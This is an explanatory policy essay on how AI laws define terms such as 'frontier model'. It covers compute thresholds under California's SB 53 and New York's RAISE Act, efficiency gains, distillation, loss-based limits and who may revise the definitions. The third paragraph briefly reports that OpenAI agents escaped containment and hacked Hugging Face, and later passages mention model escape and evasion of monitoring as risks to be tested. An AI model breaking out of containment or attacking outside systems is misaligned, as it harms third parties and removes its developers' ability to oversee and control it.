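# Who should decide contested technical definitions in AI regulation

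## What a legal definition does, and why AI terms are disputed

Laws on artificial intelligence impose duties only on some systems and companies. Lawmakers specify which ones by defining categories such as "frontier model" or "general-purpose AI model". A company inside a category may have to publish safety documents or report incidents. Engineers, lawyers and developers disagree about what several of these categories cover, so somebody needs the authority to decide, either in general or in a particular case. The adjudicator, meaning whoever holds that authority, may be a legislature, an agency, a court, a panel of experts or a standards committee.

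Legal definitions are either statutory, set in a law passed by a legislature, or regulatory, set in a rule that an agency issues under powers given by a law. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, agencies can write more detailed definitions than legislatures and change them faster. A statute takes far more effort to pass, but it gives a definition democratic legitimacy and better protection against court challenges. Many regimes combine a broad statutory definition with a more detailed regulatory one.

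California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, shows how much a law's effect can depend on its definitions. The act requires developers of frontier models to report certain safety incidents. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether OpenAI had to report the hack depended on how the act defines the models it covers and the incidents that count. State officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The argument that followed was about what the act should cover. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said the governor should have signed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the act, as Quiroz-Gutierrez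 reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Three disputed terms

A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models of its time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven in May 2026. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave eight examples as of March 2025, and no model appears on both lists. To avoid tracking this changing group, several US states use a fixed threshold. They define a frontier model as a foundation model (one that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. People disagree about whether the category should cover the best models of the day, models above a fixed level of ability, or models that nobody yet understands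 well. Under the last definition, a model would leave the category once regulators became familiar with it, however powerful it was.

"General-purpose AI model" is the EU AI Act's term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. "Competently" and "wide" are both matters of degree. The act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. People also disagree about whether the model is the right thing to regulate. Sexton points out that rules for models do not cover OpenAI Codex or the open-source OpenClaw, which are agentic systems (software through which a model operates a computer). Bommasani and colleagues note that when a second company modifies a developer's model, lawmakers have to decide which duties fall on each company.

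In 2011 Nevada enacted the first US law on driverless cars, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators soon noticed that this covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, because their computers also took control for a moment without the driver. To avoid effectively banning most new models, the legislature repealed the law and replaced it with one that had a more detailed definition, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI. The disagreement over "autonomous" is about how much a machine must do, and for how long, before the human no longer counts as being in charge.

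### Facts, measurements and values

Some disputes over these words are about facts, such as whether a particular model can find and exploit a software flaw without help. Others are about measurement, such as how to test for that ability and what the tester should count. Still others are about values, such as how large a risk must be to justify a duty, given the burden on those who must comply.

Facts and measurement are hard to separate in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill on a simulated network called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that no model completed the exercise until the testers gave it a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A laboratory that stopped sooner could have concluded that the models lacked the ability.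 Two careful testers might therefore disagree about what a model can do only because they let it try for different lengths of time. They could resolve the dispute by raising the budget and running the test again.

Counting compute raises similar questions. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, accounted for 90 to 99% of total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data and to train models further in reasoning, and current rules often leave that compute out. Specialists can work out how much each activity contributes to a model's ability and propose a counting method on that basis.

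A better test does not settle a dispute over values. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had two quite different definitions of the models it covered. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models above a compute threshold, and also any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one above the threshold. After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance criterion and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. They kept the initial compute threshold the same. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the earlier version guarded against missing powerful models that needed little compute, while the later one guarded against covering models that cost little to train.

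An engineer can estimate which models each version of a definition would cover, but engineering knowledge isn't enough to decide which mistake is worse. If the law wrongly covers a cheap model, a small developer has to pay to comply, and if it wrongly exempts a dangerous one, strangers may be harmed. Two people who agree on every number can still disagree about which risk to accept, and knowing more about neural networks wouldn't show which of them is right. Expertise therefore settles questions of fact and measurement better than questions of value, though the two aren't perfectly separate. For example, whoever sets the budget for a hacking test also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether it is worse to understate a model's ability or to spend more on testing it.

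### Clear cases, borderline cases, rules and standards

The standard illustration of a vague legal term is the rule "no vehicles in the park", from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An automobile is plainly a vehicle, and Hart called such clear cases the core of the word's meaning. He called debatable cases, such as bicycles, toy cars and airplanes, the "penumbra". If a law used "frontier model" without defining it, the strongest model that a leading company sells would be in the core, while a much smaller model trained on its outputs would be in the penumbra.

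Knowing the purpose of the park rule helps, but it can also show that the rule fits that purpose badly. If the aim was to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, since it bans vehicles that emit none. If the aim was to stop loud music, the rule is under-inclusive, since it misses loudspeakers that are not in vehicles. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes these terms from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer.

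A more precise definition can still fit the technology badly. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recording devices, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from such drives, the court applied the definition as written and found that the Act did not cover the Rio. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", which was obsolete within six years of its passage.

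Lawmakers can also leave some of the content of the law for later. *Rules Versus Standards*, a 1992 article by the Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules from standards by whether someone settles what the law requires before people act or only afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because drivers know in advance what it forbids and a court has only to establish how fast the car was going. "Drive safely" is a standard, and a judge decides what it required after the crash. A rule takes more effort to write, because someone must work out the answer beforehand, but a standard takes more effort each time a person has to predict what it requires or a court has to apply it. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice where similar situations recur often, and standards where cases are rare and varied.

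Kaplow's reasoning supports both standards and rules for frontier AI. Few companies train such models and each generation differs from the last, which favours standards. But a developer commits a great deal of money before a large training run begins and needs to know its duties by then, which favours rules.

### From compute to capability to risk

Most of the rules now in force rely on proxies, measurable things that stand in for the risk that legislators care about. Risk is very hard to measure, so legislators turn to capability. Capability is also hard to measure, and nobody can test it until the model exists, so they turn to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate training compute in advance, and data centre operators may be able to check the figure. Each substitution makes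 the rule easier to apply but moves it further from its purpose.

The link from compute to capability weakens as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5, as computing became cheaper and methods improved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A definition of "frontier model" based only on a threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude these models.

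Using a different proxy does not remove the difficulty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model compresses text. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

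Even an accurate measure of a model's capability can fail to predict its risk. A model that only a few vetted researchers can use poses a different danger from an equally capable one that anyone can download. A model with modest capabilities can do widespread harm if employers and welfare offices rely on it. Bommasani and colleagues criticise compute thresholds for ignoring how developers distribute models and how people adopt them. A legal threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

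Critics sometimes overstate what defenders claim for compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination by other means, and Bommasani and colleagues reach much the same position. This approach addresses over-inclusion well, since a regulator can examine a harmless model and release it from further duties, but it addresses under-inclusion less well because nobody examines a model that the filter has missed.

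### Regulating conduct instead

Some legal scholars would rather not define AI. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI because the technologies are so varied and change so fast. They think even a thoughtful definition can soon prove too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. They cite California's law on social media bots, which defines bots so broadly that a person carrying a smartphone might count as one. Their main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns" by prohibiting harmful behaviour, whoever or whatever engages in it. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, they recommend deciding case by case under six functional criteria, a task they think generally suits courts better than legislators. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and want it to be short-lived.

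This is sound advice for many harms. The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, and prosecutors can enforce it without deciding what a frontier model is. But terms that describe conduct can also be unclear. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it made it a crime to share a password with a partner or look at social media at work. Prosecutors brought several cases on readings of that kind before the courts narrowed the law.

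A ban on harmful conduct also applies mainly after someone has misbehaved. Much AI legislation imposes duties earlier, such as requiring a developer that has done nothing wrong to publish a risk assessment. The law therefore still needs a way to determine which developers are covered, whether by a numerical threshold, a list or an official's decision. Casey and Lemley partly concede this in their fallback position, which assigns unavoidable definitions to regulators and individual cases to courts.

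### Four jobs and six tests

An adjudicator may write a definition, revise it, apply it to a case, or review that application. Different bodies can do these jobs. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, contained a broad definition of "dual-use foundation model" and a temporary compute threshold. It directed the Department of Commerce to set more detailed technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the department set those conditions, each company could apply the temporary threshold by counting its own computing operations, and a dispute over the result might have ended in court. Questions of value matter most when writing or revising a definition, and questions of fact matter most when applying it, so a body that does one job well may be a poor choice for another.

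Six tests help compare the candidates. Accuracy is how rarely the adjudicator wrongly includes or excludes a case. Predictability is whether a developer can tell, before acting, which duties it will owe. Speed of revision is how quickly a definition is updated after the technology changes.

Outside verifiability means that someone other than the regulated company can check whether a model falls in the category. Citing an earlier AI law in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not. Legitimacy means that people on the losing side of a decision still have reason to accept the authority of whoever made it. Elected legislators have a strong claim to legitimacy, stronger than that of officials with wide discretion over which models to regulate.

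The last test is resistance to capture, in which interested parties come to steer the body that is supposed to judge them. In AI this risk is tied to the need for expertise, because the companies hold much of the evidence. Kaplan remarked, when publishing Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, that laboratories rarely share such data. To check whether its definition still fits, an adjudicator may have to ask the companies it regulates for evidence.

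## Fixed numerical thresholds

A legislature can define "frontier model" by writing a number into the statute. Each developer is then the first to apply the definition, by comparing its own models with that number. California, New York and Illinois have all taken this approach, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. It works only if people can count operations reliably and if the threshold still covers the right models a few years later.

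### Counting operations

A language model is mostly a very large collection of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For every token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. That gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

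Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those the formula takes the active parameters alone.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters (200 billion) on 5 × 10^13 tokens (50 trillion). Training takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk and below the 10^26 in the American state laws. The developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations on post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. California's SB 53 counts post-training, so the model is now a frontier model under that law.

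Someone who does not know a model's parameter count can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives the calculation for a single chip. An Nvidia A100, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year, and a real run would need more because chips rarely reach their rated speed. A data centre operator can make this estimate without seeing the model.

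Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method of counting exists, but think the details matter little while the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, since an error of 20% then amounts to less than two months of growth. That is reassuring for the industry as a whole, but the counting method can still decide whether a single model near the threshold is covered. In the same example, most of the post-training might be reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 10^14 tokens of attempts would take 4 × 10^25 operations. Adjusting the parameters would take the remaining 10^25 operations of post-training. A developer who left out the attempts would arrive at a total of 7 × 10^25 and conclude that SB 53 did not apply.

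The act's wording supports the larger total. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, developers must count compute from the first training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". It is less clear whether they must count compute used beforehand to generate synthetic training data. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act mentions synthetic data, but California's list does not.

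### Where 10^26 came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, brought a threshold of 10^26 training operations into American policy. Companies had to notify the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model above that threshold. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 at the time, so the main threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

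The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended. That same month the Commerce Department used it to identify "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the new administration dropped before companies had to comply. California's vetoed SB 1047 had also used the threshold, and the state's SB 53 adopted it in September 2025. Under SB 53 a frontier model must also be designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks and trained on broad data. Practically every large language model meets those conditions, so whether a model is covered nearly always depends on the compute threshold.

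The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, and it separately covered some models that developers make by copying a frontier model's behaviour. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act follows California in using 10^26 operations for models and $500 million in revenue for large developers. Illinois set the same compute threshold in SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

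The three states' shared number is better described as one legislature's judgment that two others copied than as three separate judgments that the number is right. It came from an executive order, which had offered it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could produce a better one. Uniformity is still useful, because a developer can do one calculation for all three states.

### What attaches to the model and what to the company

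SB 53 contains three nested definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model above the compute threshold. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or started to, and that itself used or intends to use compute above the threshold. A firm therefore does not become a frontier developer by lightly adapting another company's frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

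The heavier duties fall on large developers. According to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly, legislators limited the safety frameworks to these developers during drafting and gave developers below $500 million a less demanding transparency report. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, lists the large developers' duties, including a framework that they must update every year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
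|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes, in a basic form | Yes, with summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state assessments of risk from internal use of models | No | Yes |

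"Catastrophic risk" also has a numerical definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the scale at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and lists the ways a model might contribute, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or escape from its developer's control. The Assembly analysis adds that legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm. A hack by a model well above the compute threshold can therefore be unreportable, and a different compute threshold would not change that.

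The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, but it measures danger poorly. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell yet has only the duties of a small firm. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, and a year is a long time in this industry.

### The case for a number

Heim and Koessler make the most careful case for compute thresholds. Training compute is easy to calculate and is known before training starts. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model, if the design and training method stay the same. More compute also means more spending. At a rental price of two dollars an hour for each chip, the 10,000 chip-years in the estimate above would cost about $175 million, and a company with that much to spend can afford to write a safety framework. A compute threshold therefore spares university groups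 and most startups without a separate exemption.

These points make a strong case that a statutory number is predictable. It also has legitimacy, because elected legislators chose it in public. It is less clear that outsiders can verify whether a developer has crossed the threshold. A data centre operator could check a developer's total, but SB 53 does not assign that task to operators, and a company that believes it is below the threshold does not have to submit its calculations to anyone.

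The argument about evasion also holds only for "a given design and training method", and methods improve constantly. Heim and Koessler fairly treat this as gradual progress rather than circumvention, but the effect for a regulator is the same, since a model that would once have been above the threshold ends up below it.

### More models above the line

Computing is also getting cheaper, so more companies can afford a training run of any given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed the legal threshold of 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 will exceed the one at 10^26. Epoch AI expected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It added that its projections probably understate the totals once a threshold is well behind the frontier, because smaller models are less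 likely to be notable enough for its database or to be publicly documented.

Kumar and Manning compared these totals with a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. That threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year. The totals for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, so the comparable figure is about 60 models over four years. By the end of 2028, the fixed threshold of 10^25 would therefore have covered roughly two to five times as many models as the relative one. For 10^26 the totals are closer, and the low end of the forecast is below 60. The over-inclusion that critics fear is thus mainly a problem for 10^25 in this decade, and for 10^26 somewhat later.

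Covering many models is a fault only if the law was meant to cover a few. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone build a weapon, the hundredth such model can too. But as the number of covered models grows, so does the burden on smaller developers and on whichever office has to read the reports.

### Frontier models below the line

These forecasts estimate how many models will exceed a given amount of compute, but not whether the most capable models will be among them. Many may not be, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, as Kaplan disclosed that December. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

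Many of the models fall below the threshold even when post-training is counted. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's statement that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The totals are therefore the ones that SB 53 requires.

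How SB 53 applies to Anthropic depends on the word "most" in Kaplan's statement. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of training, replied in that discussion that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If one of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue makes it a large one, so it must publish a framework. But it must publish transparency reports only for new frontier models, and a Claude model below the threshold is not one, however capable it is. Anthropic also would not have to report a critical safety incident that involved only models below the threshold. Nesov thinks several versions of Opus, a widely used Claude model, are probably below it. Anthropic can still publish safety reports on those versions voluntarily.

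A company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have no obligations under SB 53, even with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. No leading developer is known to be in that position, but one could now deliberately stay below the threshold without giving up much capability.

The disclosure also bears on whether outsiders can verify how much compute a model was trained with. Nesov, an informed observer working from public evidence, had earlier guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, which put them on the wrong side of the legal threshold. After Kaplan's post, Nesov reconciled the calculation with a figure four times lower by changing assumptions about the number format, the model's size, the ratio of training text to parameters and how efficiently the chips ran. Outsiders can't observe any of these. Forecasts of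 model counts also start from public estimates of past training runs, so if those estimates were too high, the forecasts probably are as well.

### What a sixfold gain does to a fixed number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many capability tests on a single scale and used it to estimate how fast training methods improve. Their figure is about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the compute. If that rate holds, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after t years is

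10^26 ÷ 6^t

The same ability takes 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two, and about 4.6 × 10^23 after three. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. On this estimate, a developer could use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the legal threshold, to build a model by December 2026 as capable as one at the threshold on signing day.

The sixfold rate is an average with wide uncertainty. Nesov guesses that pretraining became about three times more efficient during 2026, which would allow a developer to match a run of 3 × 10^26 operations with 10^26. Even at that slower rate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall tenfold in about two years.

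Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower a threshold and to raise it. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it. Legislators would have reason to raise it if experience shows that models just above the line are fairly harmless, or if cheaper computing starts to bring in companies that can't afford to comply. Society's defences also matter, because a hacking tool is less dangerous once everybody has fixed the flaws it exploits.

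Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the legislature meant by "frontier", which the figure of 10^26 does not settle. If it meant every model above a fixed level of ability, the threshold should fall each year. If it meant the best models of the day, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. If it meant unfamiliar models, the threshold should rise as regulators learn more.

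### Distillation and inference

Some capable models fall below a training threshold for reasons unrelated to the general rate of progress. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Training a student with 3 × 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, about 1.8% of the threshold, although the student may gain much of what the teacher learned from a far larger run. SB 53 counts the computation used to train a model and to modify that same model later. Training a separate teacher is neither, so the natural reading excludes the teacher's computation from the student's total.

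The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This rule classifies a model by the source of its ability instead of the size of its last training run. It is hard to apply, since developers often train on text from many models at once and may not know which model wrote a given web page. Distillation may already matter for leading models. Nesov speculates that one recent Opus model drew partly on the larger Mythos 5.

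The other gap is inference, the compute a model uses when it runs after training. A model that works on a problem for longer often does better. In the hacking exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute saw no success until it allowed 30 million tokens. For the 200-billion-parameter model in the worked example, producing that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, around a ten-millionth of the compute that trained it. An amount of compute too small to register in the legal total can therefore determine whether a model completes the exercise.

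Post-training once seemed to pose a similar problem. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited evidence that post-training enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. They still recommended counting only pretraining compute, because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to recalculate each time. Reinforcement learning has since come to use a lot of compute, so on this point SB 53's cumulative count now looks better than their advice. But their practical objection still applies, because a series of small updates can push a model over a cumulative threshold months after its release.

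### A lower number, or a moving one

The most direct fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that frontier developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with power to act on them. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the proposal covers models above 10^25 operations, and companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A threshold of 10^25 would cover the Claude models that took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the proposal would regulate Anthropic more strictly than current state law does.

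The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill along these lines in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Kumar and Manning's forecast of up to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 lends this some support. Sacks has a point if a bill covers every model that passes the compute threshold. But if the developer must also pass a dollar threshold, startups are not covered until they grow large enough to pass it.

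Lowering the threshold also helps only briefly. With a sixfold gain each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore restore the original coverage for roughly that long, and a state bill can easily take a year to draft, pass and bring into force.

A relative threshold avoids repeated amendments, keeps the number of covered models steady, and matches the idea of a frontier model as one of the best of its time. It is less predictable, however, because a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large pretraining run, which the company has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If so, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would rise to 1.5 × 10^26, and the model in the worked example, at 1.1 × 10^26, would no longer be covered even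 though it had not changed. Applying the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run, and public estimates of such figures have just proved unreliable. The leading companies would therefore have to be required to report their runs, and an office would have to publish the current number.

### Measuring ability instead

Because efficiency gains break the link between compute and ability, a legislature could try to measure ability directly. The usual objection is that any single test soon becomes too easy. Ho and colleagues designed a scale to address this problem by comparing models that never took the same tests, and a law could in principle set its threshold as a score on such a scale. A law could also use "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by an estimate of how much methods have improved. Heim and Koessler consider capability tests and effective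 compute more closely tied to risk than raw compute. They would not use either as a first filter, however, because capability tests come too late and effective compute is much harder to measure. They also suggest adding a count of users so that the law covers very widely used models.

Pretraining loss looked like a possible compromise in late 2026. A developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, and unlike raw compute, it improves when methods improve. OpenAI's Pachocki had proposed using it to set voluntary limits that laboratories would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed it as one good candidate for the better measures the field needs. A legislature could also write a loss figure into a statute.

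A fixed limit might become outdated sooner than planned if progress speeds up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. OpenAI had measured each model's loss on the same code, which it kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. A legal limit set 0.05 below the best model's loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate and about four months at the new one. Progress in measured capabilities did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why.

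Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a law based on loss would have placed it ahead of the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Such a law would also give laboratories a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which worries Kaplan because that stage brings its own problems in keeping models under control.

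Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limits on loss as one part of a larger scheme but think developers could game them. For example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, and so have a poor loss, but could still do almost anything its developer wanted. Pachocki had already conceded that losses are hard to compare between laboratories because they use different test data. A statute would need a common, secret set of test text and somebody trustworthy to keep it.

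Anthropic prefers to combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators working inside the laboratories. This combination is probably closer to what legislators care about than any single figure. But developers could not apply it alone, as they could a published number, because the evaluators would have to decide which results count.

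### Counting the company's money

The remaining option is to define which companies are regulated and apply the law to whatever they build. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* offers annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion, as example thresholds and calls for regular review of the figures. The revenue figure in Anthropic's 2026 framework is five times higher.

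Spending has advantages as a trigger. Accountants already audit it, and better training methods do not lower the ability that a billion dollars buys; if anything, they raise it. A spending test covers distilled models and models that perform best with a lot of inference, because it depends on who made them. It also covers laboratories with rich investors but no customers, which a revenue test leaves out.

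However, a small team with an efficient method could build something dangerous for far less than $1 billion, and companies would argue about what counts as AI research, much as they do now over research tax credits. A large bank might spend that sum on AI without training anything near the frontier. These errors seem more tolerable than those that compute thresholds now produce, at least for duties that concern an organisation's conduct, such as publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers. For duties about a particular model, the law still needs a way to identify which models it covers. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the choice of which companies to subject to these policies as one that will shape California's approach for years.

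SB 53's $500 million revenue test cannot bring in developers that the compute threshold misses. It applies only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so it can only lighten the duties of developers already covered.

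## Who may revise a definition, and what courts allow

Only the California legislature can change the threshold in SB 53, even if many capable models fall below it. Other laws and bills let an agency change the threshold, and some let legislators block the change. These arrangements differ in how quickly revisions can be made and in whether the reviser may change the threshold, the quantity it applies to, or the whole definition. In the United States, courts also limit how far an agency can go beyond the words of its statute.

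### An agency that only advises

SB 53 assigns the review of its definitions to the California Department of Technology, which otherwise approves and oversees the state's own computing projects. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It reports its recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to act on them.

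On its page for public comments, the California Department of Technology reproduces the five things that the act tells it to consider:

- thresholds in international standards and federal law, with an instruction to follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments
- how early a developer can tell that a definition will cover it, preferably before training or deployment begins
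- how simple it is to work out whom the definition covers
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer

A preference for early, simple and verifiable answers favours counting compute over testing capability. The list omits how closely a definition tracks danger and how easily a developer could evade it. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had recommended both criteria to the experts advising the state. The department can still propose a capability test, since the act calls for definitions that reflect technological developments, but such a test would do badly on three of the five considerations.

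The department also has limited evidence. It collected comments through a public form until June 2026, told contributors to leave out confidential or proprietary information, and reserved the right to publish every response under the sender's name. Developers tend to keep their training compute secret, so the form was unlikely to attract the most useful figures. Six months after the form closed, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold. The department may consider the disclosure as recent evidence, but it had no power to demand it.

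In August 2026, California's register of agency reports listed no filings under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department does not appear to have published its recommendations since then, and its first deadline is 1 January 2027.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the act covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators replaced that power with the department's annual report to address opponents' concerns. In the same round of changes, they excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The Attorney General's power would have been the quickest way to bring any of those models back under the act. The annual review ensures only that legislators receive advice, so the law firm BCLP overstates its effect when it writes, in *From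 Veto to Victory*, that the review "ensures the regulation stays current".

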